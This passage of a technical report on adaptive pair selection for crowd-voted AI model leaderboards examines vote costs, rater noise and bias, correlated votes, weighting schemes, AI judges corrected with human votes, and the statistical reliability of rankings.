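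Tests on logged votes capture real human disagreement, but the voters answered before the new design chose any pairs. These tests therefore can't show whether people would take longer, get tired or leave if the design kept showing them closely matched pairs.

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected live votes on assistants that ten AI agents had trained. NVIDIA Instruct, NVIDIA's own assistant built from the same base model, served as a reference. The site sampled uniformly at first and later showed more pairs with close ratings. In the second of two voting rounds, it also gave half the comparisons to the three models then ranked third to fifth.

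This didn't settle the order at the top, so Huang and colleagues ran another short round with only three leading models. In 65 comparisons with the assistant trained by GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA Instruct won 39 and lost 18. Using the T2 stopping rule's calculation, those 57 decisive votes give about 4.0 units of evidence for NVIDIA Instruct, but T2 would require at least 6.9 at c = 0.001. All the voters used the same adaptive site, so the study can't show whether uniform sampling would have needed more votes.

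*RAVEN-Eval* (Jia, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used adaptive pairing to reduce the work of checking its automatic ranking. Five experts compared AI-generated videos in 50 tasks. Each model first took part in four random comparisons per task. A separate adaptive schedule then chose pairs for each expert, and the researchers updated that expert's ranking after every ten judgements. A rule based on rank correlations ended the voting. The study did not aim to measure how well the schedule itself worked.

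### When fewer votes don't save money

An adaptive design may save a much smaller share of the money than of the votes, because it replaces easy comparisons with hard ones, which can take longer. At 50 cents for a 90-second vote, as in the earlier pay example, the 6,800 random votes in Arena's test would cost $3,400. If the 4,400 adaptive votes each took 30% longer, they would cost $2,860, so using 35% fewer votes would save only 16% of the money.

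That assumes every adaptive vote takes longer. If 20% of pairs are close under uniform sampling and 80% under the adaptive design, and only votes on close pairs take 30% longer, the cost falls by 24%. The adaptive design stops saving money once its average vote takes 54% longer than one under uniform sampling.

It is unclear how much longer close pairs take to judge. Jia and colleagues argue that subtle differences between videos demand more expertise and attention, which raises costs and may make raters less consistent, but they give no timings. Careful judgement can be slow. When Chiang and colleagues asked experts to fact-check chatbot answers, each comparison took three to five minutes, which would cost $1.00 to $1.67 per vote at $20 an hour.

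Ties can also reduce the saving. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos assume that equal items tie a third of the time, and under their formula random pairs tie about 14% of the time. If the ranking ignores ties, an adaptive design that shows mostly close pairs therefore needs more votes to get the same number of decisive ones. The next table combines the effect of ties with the extra judging time. It covers the extreme case where every adaptive vote goes to a nearly equal pair, and it counts savings in decisive votes.

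| What changes on close pairs | Cost if the design saves 35% of votes | Cost if the design saves 5% of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% lower | 5% lower |
| Each vote takes 30% longer | 16% lower | 24% higher |
| A third of votes are ties | 16% lower | 22% higher |
| Both | 9% higher | 59% higher |

Real voters may produce fewer ties on close pairs than assumed here. In the first round of RSI Arena, 22% of accepted votes were "tie" or "both are bad". In the later round with only three leading models, about 11% named no winner. That evidence isn't conclusive, because the later round had only 121 votes and its models may have given fewer bad answers. A ranking method that uses ties as evidence of a small gap would also lose less than the table suggests.

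Fatigue could reduce the saving even more than slow judgements. If tired raters choose the better model 58% of the time instead of 60%, settling the pair takes about 57% more votes. That would cancel a 35% saving in votes even if each vote took the same time as before.

The savings in computing costs are more certain. Each vote requires two answers, so collecting 35% fewer votes means generating 35% fewer answers, however long people take to judge them. The computing bill falls by less than 35% if the adaptive design mostly shows leading models and these cost more to run.

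Paid raters also cost money while they wait for the next pair. In the example with 90-second judgements, suppose the adaptive design saves 35% of the votes but each remaining vote takes 30% longer. A wait of about 21 seconds before every vote would then use up the rest of the saving.

Assigning comparisons in batches avoids most of this waiting but makes the choice of pairs less accurate. In Goldberger and Rudi's simulations, splitting the budget into 32 batches raised the final error by 5% to 8% compared with choosing one evaluation at a time. With four batches, the error rose by 31% to 145%.

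## Noisy, careless and inconsistent raters

Chen and colleagues' optimality results assume identical judges who vote independently. Real raters click the wrong button, guess when they are bored, apply the same unusual taste across their votes, or prefer whichever answer looks longer. Some of these faults only increase the number of votes needed, but others can leave the models in the wrong order, either because voting stops too soon or because every new vote repeats the same mistake.

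### Random mistakes

Suppose voters accidentally choose the answer they like less in a share ε of all votes. If A would otherwise win a share p of its votes against B, it now wins a share p′, where

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

If a fraction ε of votes are mistakes, model A's lead over 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. The number of votes needed for a close pair is inversely proportional to the square of that lead, so it rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)². This factor is 1.56 if 10% of votes are mistakes and 2.78 if 20% are. A pair with a 60% win rate would then need about 540 or 960 votes, respectively, instead of 343.

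The order stays the same as long as ε is below one half, because A still wins most of the votes. The stopping rule also remains valid for a single pair, since the votes are still independent and have a fixed win rate. Mistakes in 10% of votes shrink a 35-point gap to 28 points but a 400-point gap to 272, so with more than two models, the gaps no longer add up exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula requires. The mismatch can matter when some pairs get far more votes than others.

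The vote counts given earlier for Arena's gaps already reflect such mistakes, because Arena calculates the gaps from real votes. If 10% of votes were mistakes and voters stopped making them, a 51% win rate would rise to 51.25%, and the pair would need 36% fewer votes.

Wrong votes do much more harm when someone chooses which votes to change than when they occur at random. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, estimated how much each of 57,477 Arena votes affected the ranking. Reversing three well-chosen votes changed which model came first, while up to 30 random changes barely affected the order. Thirty votes are only 0.05% of the total, so this result doesn't show what a 10% error rate would do. Three votes can decide first place only if the two leading models are almost tied, and in that case the T2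 stopping rule would have kept the voting open. Producing a new order that was also clear of the confidence intervals took about 13 times as many changes on average.

### How consistent raters are

Asking people to judge the same two answers again gives a rough estimate of ε. If a rater has a stable preference and makes independent mistakes with probability ε, the probability a that they choose the same answer twice satisfies 2a − 1 = (1 − 2ε)². The number of votes needed therefore rises by a factor of 1/(2a − 1).

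*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports such a test. Ten people judged pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had asked in the past, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. By the formula, this means that 20% of votes are mistakes and 2.78 times as many votes are needed. The true error rate may be lower, because answering "about the same" the second time also counted as not repeating the choice.

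People are more consistent when the question is more concrete. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. They gave the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity, and the two ratings never differed by more than one point. Judging similarity doesn't require a preference, so these figures probably overstate how often people would repeat their votes.

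In the best-known check on Arena's voters, Chiang and colleagues (2024) asked experts to judge 160 old battles again. The experts agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because GPT-4-Turbo took part in every battle and won most of them. Two raters who each independently choose the favourite 85% of the time would agree on about 75% of battles.

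The win rates are more informative. GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of the original votes against Llama-2-13B and 76% against GPT-3.5-Turbo, but it won about 88% and 86% of the experts' votes. Flipping about 9% and 13% of the experts' votes, respectively, would produce the original win rates. If the difference came entirely from random mistakes, ordinary voters would need 1.5 to 1.9 times as many votes as experts to settle a close pair. These estimates are rough because they are based on only 160 battles.

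Raters can have low agreement without contradicting one another. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people who compared the same research proposals gave the same verdict only 44% of the time, but they preferred opposite proposals only 10% of the time. In most disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. Such ties increase the number of votes needed, as they do on Arena, but they don't push the ranking towards the wrong model.

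### Close pairs may attract more mistakes

An adaptive design sends most of its votes to close pairs, so it is affected more than uniform sampling if people make more mistakes on those pairs. People seem less consistent when answers are similar. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), 20 graduate students compared answers to 50 questions, and a different student judged each pair again with the answers in the opposite order. The two verdicts were inconsistent for 14.5% of pairs in an easy set and 33.2% in a set with more evenly matched answers. These rates include disagreement between people as well as their mistakes.

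The three-day test showed a similar pattern. People repeated 74% of their choices when they had first found one answer much better, and 59% when they had found it only slightly better. With just 75 repeats, that difference could be due to chance. Arena's relabelling test can't be used to check the pattern because it included no close pairs of models.

Two closely matched models can give different answers. If one is clearly better at coding and the other at writing, voters may agree about each question even though the models tie overall. However, *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) found that AI judges agreed least when comparing Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-14B, two models from the same family.

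Such mistakes can reduce the saving from allocating votes well. In the earlier example, where A leads B by 0.1 and B leads C by 0.5, the best allocation needs about 5,700 votes and uniform sampling about 11,050, a saving of 48%. If voters make mistakes in 20% of the votes on A–B and none on the other pairs, the totals rise to about 15,400 and 19,300, and the saving falls to 20%. This assumes that the vote model allows for the mistakes. Uniform sampling is affected less because much of its evidence about A and B comes from votes comparing each of them with C. If mistakes were equally common on every pair, both totals would rise by the same factor and the saving would stay at 48%.

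### Raters of unequal quality

When some raters are more careful than others, counting every vote equally wastes part of the careful raters' work. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, dealt with this by estimating the raters' quality together with the items' scores. In their model, Crowd-BT, each rater k has a number ηₖ between 0 and 1:

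P(rater k prefers A) = ηₖ · w + (1 − ηₖ) · (1 − w)

Here w is A's Bradley–Terry win rate. A rater with η = 1 votes as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and one with η = 0.5 guesses at random. A rater with η below 0.5 tends to choose the worse item, so the model treats that rater's vote for one item as evidence for the other.

*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2025) uses a simpler description, in which a rater makes a real judgement with probability q, the rater's quality, and otherwise picks a winner at random. Its method, BBQ, first estimates the probability that each vote was a real judgement, given the current estimates of the scores and the rater's quality. It then updates the scores and qualities, weighting each vote by that probability, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

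Suppose a rater has q = 0.8 and judges a pair in which one model wins 90% of real judgements. The chance that the vote was a real judgement is 88% if the rater chooses the favourite and 44% if the rater chooses the underdog. For two equally good models, the chance is 80% whichever one the rater chooses.

Votes on close pairs show very little about which raters are careful. For telling whether a rater always judges properly or guesses half the time, a vote on a pair with a 90% win rate gives about 90 times as much evidence as a vote on a pair with a 55% win rate. An adaptive design that would otherwise show only close pairs therefore has to include some easier ones or use separate checks to assess its raters.

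BBQ helped most when many raters were unreliable. Aczel and colleagues tested it on comparisons of compressed images. They repeatedly drew random samples of the votes and checked whether each method picked the same winner as it had on the full data. With unscreened raters, BBQ picked the same winner in 62% of samples, Crowd-BT in 33%, and a Bayesian Bradley–Terry model that ignores rater quality in 24%. With screened raters, all three did so in about 99%. These percentages measure stability rather than accuracy, but BBQ was also the only method that correctly ranked the reference image first on the full unscreened data.

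The improvement was much smaller for the whole order. With unscreened raters, BBQ's rankings of the samples misordered 7.2% of pairs relative to its ranking of the full data, compared with 7.5% for the model that ignored rater quality. Estimating rater quality can even make the result less stable. On a dataset of human votes on chatbots, Crowd-BT kept its original winner in 86% of samples, compared with 97% for the model without rater quality. Both quality and scores are hard to estimate when each person casts only a few votes.

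### Choosing raters as well as pairs

An evaluator can save more votes by choosing good raters than by weighting all raters' votes correctly. For a close pair, a vote from a rater of quality q gives q² times as much evidence as one from a perfect rater. The table shows how many votes this implies for a pair with a 55% win rate at c = 0.001, when half the raters are perfect and the evaluator already knows each rater's quality.

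| The other half of the raters | Count all votes equally | Weight votes by quality | Ask only the perfect raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess half the time | about 2,450 | about 2,210 | about 1,380 |
| Always guess | about 5,520 | about 2,760 | about 1,380 |

If raters charge different prices, the best one to ask is the one who gives the most evidence per dollar. A rater who guesses half the time gives a quarter as much evidence as a perfect rater, so that rater is worth asking only at less than a quarter of the price.

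In practice, the evaluator has to use some votes to learn which raters are reliable. Chen, Bennett and colleagues choose the rater and the pair together, balancing learning about raters against using those who already look reliable. Chen, Jiao and Lin's extended knowledge-gradient rule also chooses both. *Adaptive Sampling for Heterogeneous Rank Aggregation from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) instead drops weaker raters as evidence against them builds up. The number of votes its algorithm needs is within a constant factor of what an algorithm that knows the best rater from the start would need.

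A public website has to accept any voter, so it mostly relies on filters. RSI Arena mixed in attention checks, in which one of the two answers was off-topic. These made up about 6% of battles in the first round and 10% in the second. Voters passed 100 of 102 checks in the first round and 161 of 167 in the second. These results show that few voters were clicking blindly, but a person can pass every check and still be poor at comparing two good answers.

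Huang and colleagues also threw out votes cast too quickly for the voter to have read both answers, along with other suspect votes. This removed 23% of the first round's ordinary votes. On a close pair, an evaluator learns more by discarding that many votes only if the people who cast them were guessing more than about half the time, assuming the remaining voters never guess.

Chiang and colleagues tried to identify bad voters by comparing their votes with earlier votes on the same pairs. In a test with 25 voters they had marked as abnormal and 25 normal ones, the stricter setting caught 13 of the abnormal voters and wrongly flagged one normal voter. The filter missed people who behaved badly only some of the time. It can also remove careful people with uncommon preferences, which would move the ranking towards the majority's taste.

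### Several votes from the same person

Many votes from one person carry less information than the same number from different people. If each rater casts m votes, and any two votes from the same rater have a correlation of r, then calculations that treat all votes as independent overstate the evidence by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. For example, with ten votes per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9.

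A correlation of 0.1 arises if half the raters choose A 66% of the time and the other half choose it 34% of the time, so it doesn't require extreme tastes. There seem to be no published estimates of this correlation for votes on chatbots, so 0.1 is an assumption.

At c = 0.001, a stopping rule should require evidence of 6.9, or odds of 1,000 to 1. If the calculation overstates the evidence by a factor of 1.9, the real evidence at stopping is only 3.6, or odds of 38 to 1, and the error is about 0.026 instead of the intended level near 0.001. The next table repeats this calculation for other numbers of votes per rater. Its last two columns give the number of votes needed for a 55% pair once the evaluator corrects for the correlation, and their cost at 50 cents per vote plus an assumed $2 to recruit each rater.

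| Votes per rater | Evidence overstated by | Error allowed without correction | Votes needed with correction | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.001 | about 1,380 | about $3,450 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.010 | about 2,070 | about $1,720 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.026 | about 2,620 | about $1,830 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 0.31 | about 8,140 | about $4,390 |

Correlated votes don't favour either model on average, but they can make the preferences of a few people look like a settled result because the margins of error are too narrow. An evaluation with a fixed number of votes would still collect every planned vote, but one with early stopping ends after about 1,380 votes when it should have continued to 2,620.

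Adaptive pair choice can make this worse. With uniform sampling of 20 models, a person who casts ten votes will probably see ten different pairs, whereas an adaptive design may show that person the only unsettled pair ten times.

Average votes per person can hide the problem. Arena's early data had about 2.7 votes per user. If every user cast that many, and the correlation between a user's votes were 0.1, treating the votes as independent would overstate the evidence by only 17%. But if one user in a hundred casts 50 votes and the rest cast two or three, the average is the same and the evidence is overstated about twofold.

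A limit on votes per person reduces the correlation but requires more people. In the table, about six votes each is cheapest, because recruiting a new person for every vote costs more than the extra votes. A limit for each pair is often better than an overall one, since it still lets people vote on many pairs. Either limit makes it harder to estimate rater quality, which requires many votes per person.

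More votes from the same people have a limited benefit. If votes from the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, a panel of 100 raters can never provide more evidence than 1,000 independent votes, however many times each person votes. At c = 0.001, that isn't enough to determine which of two models the wider public prefers when the split is 55% to 45%.

An evaluator can also keep the repeated votes and use clustered standard errors, which calculate uncertainty from differences between people rather than between votes. For T2, a rough version of this correction divides the evidence by 1.9, equivalent to raising the threshold from 6.9 to 13.1. The correction needs many raters to be reliable, so it works worst early on, when a false lead is most likely to end the voting. RSI Arena calculates its published intervals by resampling battles rather than people. The robust standard errors that Chiang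 and colleagues describe for Arena allow for a wrong vote model but don't group votes by voter.

Anytime-valid tests need a similar change. In the betting test described earlier, the gambler could bet on the share of each person's votes that go to A, instead of betting on each vote. The error guarantee then holds again if every person casts a fixed number of votes on the pair and people vote independently of one another.

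### Biases that most raters share

More votes can't correct a preference that nearly all voters share. Suppose A's answers are better by 20 Elo points when both models write at the same length, but B usually writes more, and voters' preference for long answers gives B an extra 68 points. B then appears to lead by 48 points. At c = 0.001, T2 would stop after about 730 votes and put the wrong model first. Collecting ten times as many votes would only make the wrong order look more certain.

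The figure of 68 points is realistic. In the first round of RSI Arena, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Huang and colleagues therefore added answer length, lists, headings and bold text to the Bradley–Terry model. Before this adjustment, NVIDIA Instruct led the assistant trained by GPT-6 Astra 1,182 points to 1,161. Afterwards the two were nearly level, at 1,094 and 1,095.

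The length adjustment is uncertain. The estimated effect of one standard deviation of extra length was about 29 points in the first round (95% interval −6 to 64) and about 68 in the second. The difference between these estimates is larger than many of the gaps between leading models, so the choice of estimate can change their order.

Votes also can't always separate quality from length. If A's answers were always exactly twice as long as B's, votes between the two models would fit "A is better" and "people like longer answers" equally well. The adjustment works only because lengths vary from one answer to the next, and it assumes that extra length has the same effect for every model. Longer answers may also be better. The median answer length of the assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 61 to 508 tokens between rounds, and its adjusted deficit to NVIDIA Instruct shrank from 207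 points to 35. Its answers may have become more useful, or the adjustment may have missed part of the effect of length.

Position bias is much easier to deal with. If people tend to choose the answer on the left, showing each model on the left half the time cancels the advantage. Even if the left answer won 60% of votes between two equally good answers, randomising the position would raise the number of votes needed for a close pair by only about 9%. Including position in the vote model as well would reduce that increase to about 4%.

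The hardest shared bias to correct is the tendency to miss factual errors. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between ordinary voters and experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked false statements. If most voters overlook the same convincing error, those who miss it will be rated as more reliable because they agree with the majority. Catching the error requires raters who check the facts, which makes each vote slower and more expensive.

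### Optimality with rater effects

Chen and colleagues' theory covers a wide class of vote models, so much of it should extend to raters of different quality. In the simplest case, the group of raters is fixed and the evaluator knows each rater's quality. Each combination of a pair of models and a rater is then a separate experiment, and the max–min problem divides the votes among these combinations. The same proofs should still work for the lower bound and the policies that reach it, as long as every vote costs the same. If raters arrive at random and the evaluator chooses only the pair, the evidence from a vote is an average over the raters who might cast it.

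The conditions become even less realistic. With 20 models and 100 raters to choose from, there are 19,000 combinations of pair and rater instead of 190 pairs. The exploration condition A6 would then require |log c| to be at least 361 million, up from 36,100.

Unknown rater quality adds another condition. In Crowd-BT, reversing the whole ranking and replacing every η with 1 − η leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. No number of votes can therefore distinguish one ranking with raters who are usually right from the opposite ranking with raters who are usually wrong, and D(θ) falls to zero. The prior has to exclude the second case, for example by assuming that one trusted rater is right more often than not. BBQ avoids this problem because it assumes that the worst raters only guess.

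Even in BBQ, votes on only two models can't separate rater quality from the gap between the models, because careful raters with a small gap produce the same win rate as careless raters with a large one. With three or more models, the way the gaps add up across pairs can separate them, but only weakly if all the gaps are small. The order can still be recovered when quality and gap can't be separated. However, Chen and colleagues' proof that the estimates converge assumes that different parameters always predict different votes for some pair, which is false in that case.

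The theory can also handle correlated votes if each person casts a fixed number of them. The evaluator treats all of one person's votes as a single observation and averages the likelihood over the tastes the person might have. These observations are independent, so the bound applies to the number of people instead of the number of votes. The evaluator must know the distribution of tastes, or at least describe it with a fixed number of parameters, and must choose all of a person's pairs before that person starts.

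There seems to be no proof of asymptotic optimality for a site like Arena, where new voters keep arriving. If every voter has a separate quality parameter, the number of unknowns grows with the number of votes, while Chen and colleagues' proofs keep it fixed. There also seems to be no proof for designs that choose each person's next pair based on that person's earlier votes, or for raters who charge different prices. Modeling rater effects doesn't help with biases that nearly everyone shares, because the raters' votes don't differ in a way that could reveal them.

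## How unequal sampling can change the ranking

Even careful and unbiased raters may not vote as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. For example, one chatbot may suit programmers and another may suit novelists, so that no single score per chatbot can reproduce all the win rates. The ranking then depends partly on which pairs are chosen for comparison, and collecting more votes doesn't remove this effect.

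Suppose A beats B in 52% of votes, B beats C in 70%, and A beats C in 60%. No set of scores fits all three results, because the first two imply that A should beat C about 72% of the time. The maximum-likelihood fit stays closest to the pairs with the most votes. Under uniform sampling, it ranks the models by average win rate, which is 59% for B, 56% for A and 35% for C, and B leads A by about 14 Elo points. If 96% of the votes go to A–B and 2% to each of the other pairs, A leads B by about 13 points. A takes the lead once A–B gets more than 56% of the votes, with the rest split equally between the other two pairs.

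Both results are systematic. At c = 0.001, the T2 stopping rule would declare B better after about 16,800 votes under uniform sampling, and A better after about 10,100 votes with the unequal shares. An adaptive design would move towards the second result. After a uniform start, A and B look close and C looks far behind, so the max–min allocation moves nearly all the votes to A–B. A then overtakes B, although nobody has changed how they vote. Forced exploration doesn't prevent this, because A–B still gets about 90% of the votes when the design draws a tenth of the pairs at random.

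### Two defensible winners

Model A beats every rival in direct comparison, but model B has the highest win rate against a randomly chosen rival. A company choosing between A and B would care about the direct result, while a leaderboard summarising performance against the whole field would use the average. The evaluator has to choose which ranking to estimate before collecting votes, or the sampling rule will determine it.

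The average depends on which models are being compared. If C leaves the leaderboard, A takes first place without any new votes. This can happen on real leaderboards when developers retire old models. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that removing an influential model from the data could reorder much of the ranking.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, gives a more extreme example. In it, 60% of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. Every model therefore wins 60% of its votes against every model below it, however far apart the two are, whereas the Bradley–Terry formula requires the win rate to rise with distance. If every pair has equal weight, the fit still ranks the models from a to f. But if nearly all the votes compare a with f, e with f, and b with e, the fit ranks b above a, even though a beats every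 other model. A 60% win rate corresponds to 70 Elo points, so a ends up 70 points above f, while b ends up 70 points above e and therefore 140 above f.

Haghtalab and colleagues also describe a second population with the same pairwise win rates, in which every user's favourite is a, b or c. A top three of a, b and c works well for these users, but it leaves 40% of users in the first population with only models they dislike. Nobody can tell the two populations apart by changing how single votes are chosen or weighted, so Haghtalab and colleagues propose asking each user for several comparisons.

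### Weighting votes by the chance of their pair

Inverse-probability weighting keeps the sampling rule from changing the target. It weights each vote by one over the probability that its pair was chosen. If A–B is chosen 96% of the time and the other two pairs 2% each, a vote on B–C counts 48 times as much as a vote on A–B. All three pairs then have the same total weight on average, and B ranks first, as it does under uniform sampling. Chiang and colleagues describe this weighting for Arena's scores, with equal weight per pair as the default target.

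The drawback is that rarely sampled pairs have noisy win rates. After 10,000 votes with these shares, B–C has only about 200 votes, so its win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, as large as B's lead over A in average win rate. The table shows how many votes it takes to separate A from B at c = 0.001, calculated from the example's win rates.

| Shares of A–B / B–C / A–C | How votes count | First place | Votes needed |
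|---|---|---|---|
| a third each | equally | B | about 16,800 |
| 96% / 2% / 2% | equally | A | about 10,100 |
| 96% / 2% / 2% | by inverse probability | B | about 91,000 |
| 51% / 24% / 25% | by inverse probability | B | about 14,700 |

If an adaptive design concentrates votes on A–B and the votes are weighted afterward, it takes more than five times as many votes as uniform sampling. Even the best shares for the weighted target, shown in the last row, save only about 13%. In a similar example under the Bradley–Terry model, concentrating on the close pair saved nearly half the votes, but most of that saving depended on the assumption that votes between A and B are enough to order them.

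Adaptive sampling can still help after weighting, especially when the evaluator has a narrow question. Sargent and colleagues tested this with real prompts and real answers from ten models, using a reward model in place of human voters. With 10,000 votes and inverse-probability weighting, uniform sampling identified the best model with the required confidence in 38% of runs. The rate rose to 52% when 90% of votes went to pairs involving a model that could still be the best.

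Sargent and colleagues also measured how misleading the results are without weighting. They calculated 90% confidence intervals for all 45 score gaps and recorded how often each interval contained the true value. Every rule in the table chose a tenth of its pairs at random, and the table gives figures for the gap with the worst result.

| How the rule chose most pairs | Without weighting | With weighting |
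|---|---|---|
| Among the five leading models | 40% | 88% |
| In inverse proportion to the estimated gap | 50% | 87% |
| By Arena's published 2024 rule | 88% | 88% |
| By a variant of Arena's 2025 policy | 72% | 88% |

The 2024 rule does little harm because it samples almost uniformly. The variant of the 2025 policy gives each model in the top 30% three times the weight of the others, which makes some intervals unreliable. The second rule is the closest to an adaptive ranking design because it samples close pairs more often, and its intervals miss the true value up to half the time.

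### Correcting an AI judge with human votes

Inverse-probability weighting is noisy because it divides votes by small probabilities. Sargent and colleagues' method, PP-Rank, reduces the noise by dividing a smaller quantity. The AI judge mentioned earlier predicts how people would vote on every pair, for a large pool of prompts that nobody has voted on. For one pair's win rate, the corrected estimate is

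γ · (mean prediction on the extra prompts) + mean of [(vote − γ · prediction) / π]

Here π is the probability that the pair was sampled, and γ sets the judge's weight. The second mean is over all votes on the site, with votes on other pairs counted as zero.

Suppose the judge predicts that A will win on 65% of the extra prompts, but on the prompts where people voted, A won 10 percentage points less often than predicted. With γ = 1, the estimate is 65 − 10 = 55%. The judge's bias cancels because it enters the prediction and the correction with opposite signs. With γ = 0, the estimate uses only the human votes, as in ordinary inverse-probability weighting. Sargent and colleagues choose γ from the data to minimise the error, so in large samples a useless judge does not make the estimate worse. The full method applies the same correction to the equations for the Bradley–Terry scores.

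Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, give a formula that shows how much a judge can help. They estimate an average rating instead of a ranking, but the correction is the same. With γ = 1, the squared error of the estimate is

[V − M + M/π] / T

where V is the variance of the human ratings, M is the judge's mean squared error and T is the number of items. For votes that split evenly, V is 0.25. If the pair has a 2% chance of coming up, the bracket equals 12.5 for a judge that always predicts 50%, 7.6 for one with a mean squared error of 0.15, and 0.25 for a perfect one. The middle judge would therefore reduce the number of votes needed by about 39%. Running the judge also costs money. If a prediction costs a tenth as much as a human rating, Angelopoulos and colleagues' formula for a fixed sampling rate makes the judge worth using only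 when M is below about 91% of V.

PP-Rank gives each model a range of possible ranks. As votes accumulate, the probability that all the ranges contain their models' true ranks approaches the level the evaluator chose, such as 90%, or a higher one. This holds even if the votes don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, because the true ranks are defined by the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores when every pair of models is weighted equally.

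The guarantee applies only at a single evaluation time that the evaluator fixes in advance. It doesn't hold if the evaluator checks after every vote and stops when the order looks clear, so an evaluator who relies on it can't save votes by stopping early. It also requires that the populations of prompts and voters stay fixed. Votes must be independent, every pair must keep a minimum chance of selection, and the selection rule must stabilize over time.

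Random sampling has to continue because no judge can predict every individual vote, since two people can disagree about the same two answers. The correction term divides the remaining prediction error by π, the probability of sampling a pair, so its variance grows without limit as π approaches zero. The choice of pairs would stop mattering only if the judge predicted every vote exactly, because the correction would then be zero.

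If a pair's chance of selection starts at 1 and falls in proportion to one over the square root of total votes so far, the pair would get about 2,000 of the first million votes and 4,000 of the first four million. Quadrupling total votes would reduce the error in the pair's win rate by only 29%, compared with 50% if its chance of selection stayed constant. Sargent and colleagues' theorem does not rule out this slower rate.

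In the test with ten models, adding the judge narrowed the confidence intervals for the scores by 19% and raised the share of runs that ranked all ten models correctly from 29% to 36%. In the search for the best model, it raised the success rate from 52% to 74%. These gains may be smaller with human voters, because one AI system may predict another better than it predicts people.

The largest cost reduction, 53%, comes from a simpler simulation with four models priced from $0.07 to $40 per million tokens. With a good judge, the platform could show expensive models at random less often and keep the same precision. The first column below follows from Sargent and colleagues' formula for the judge's quality.

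| Correlation between the judge's predictions and the true win probabilities | Cost reduction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52.6% |
| 0.95 | 40.7% |
| 0.71 | 14.3% |
| 0.32 | 2.0% |
| 0 | 0.2% |

Every row used 5,000 human votes, so the saving is in computing costs. The calculation covers only the answers shown to voters. The judge also needed answers to 50,000 extra prompts, which a platform without a stock of old answers would have to pay to generate.

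### Ranking without a score scale

Votes can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If each of these win rates is 60%, uniform sampling gives a three-way tie. If the C–A pair gets hardly any votes, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks A first, and if the A–B pair gets hardly any, it ranks B first.

*Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) avoids the problem by ranking items by their average win rate against all the others, which is defined whatever pattern the votes follow. In the first example, this would put B ahead of A. The algorithm compares each undecided item with a randomly chosen rival and updates only that item's record. It stops testing an item once the item's confidence interval shows which part of the ranking it belongs to. The algorithm adapts only which items it keeps testing, and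 since their rivals are always random, the votes need no weighting.

Heckel and colleagues proved that assuming the Bradley–Terry formula can reduce the number of comparisons an algorithm needs by at most a logarithmic factor, provided that all the win rates stay well away from 0 and 1. When the average win rates of n items are evenly spaced, their own adaptive algorithm, which doesn't assume the formula, needs on the order of n² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, while a non-adaptive method needs on the order of n³.

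The theorem leaves out constant factors, which matter to anyone paying for votes. In the earlier three-model example with gaps of 0.1 and 0.5, separating A from B through random rivals takes about 10,100 votes at c = 0.001, not counting the algorithm's extra safety margins. The max–min allocation takes about 5,700 and uniform sampling about 11,050. The algorithm saves few votes over uniform sampling here because, with only three models, it has few settled models to drop.

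The condition on win rates holds at the top of a crowded leaderboard. Among the first 50 models in Arena's undated snapshot, the formula gives every pair a split of 58 to 42 or closer. The condition holds less well for a leaderboard that still includes chatbots from 2023. When outcomes are almost certain, a sorting method can find the best of n items in about n log n comparisons, while Heckel and colleagues' algorithm needs on the order of n² log n.

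Relying on a formula that doesn't hold can do much more harm. Heckel and colleagues simulated ten items with Bradley–Terry win rates, then replaced some of them with random numbers. Two rival algorithms, whose guarantees depend on certain patterns in the win rates, began to fail even when the departure from Bradley–Terry was slight, while the algorithm by Heckel and colleagues kept finding the best item.

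### Inflated reliability in school assessment

Adaptive pairing can also make a ranking look more certain than it is, even when the votes fit the model perfectly. The best evidence comes from adaptive comparative judgement, where teachers or examiners compare pairs of students' work. Its users report a reliability statistic, which estimates the share of the spread in scores that reflects real differences in quality. It equals one minus the ratio of the estimated scores' average squared error to their variance.

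*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) shows by simulation that this statistic can exceed 0.8 even when the judgements are random. Random judgements fit the Bradley–Terry model with equal scores, so the true reliability is zero.

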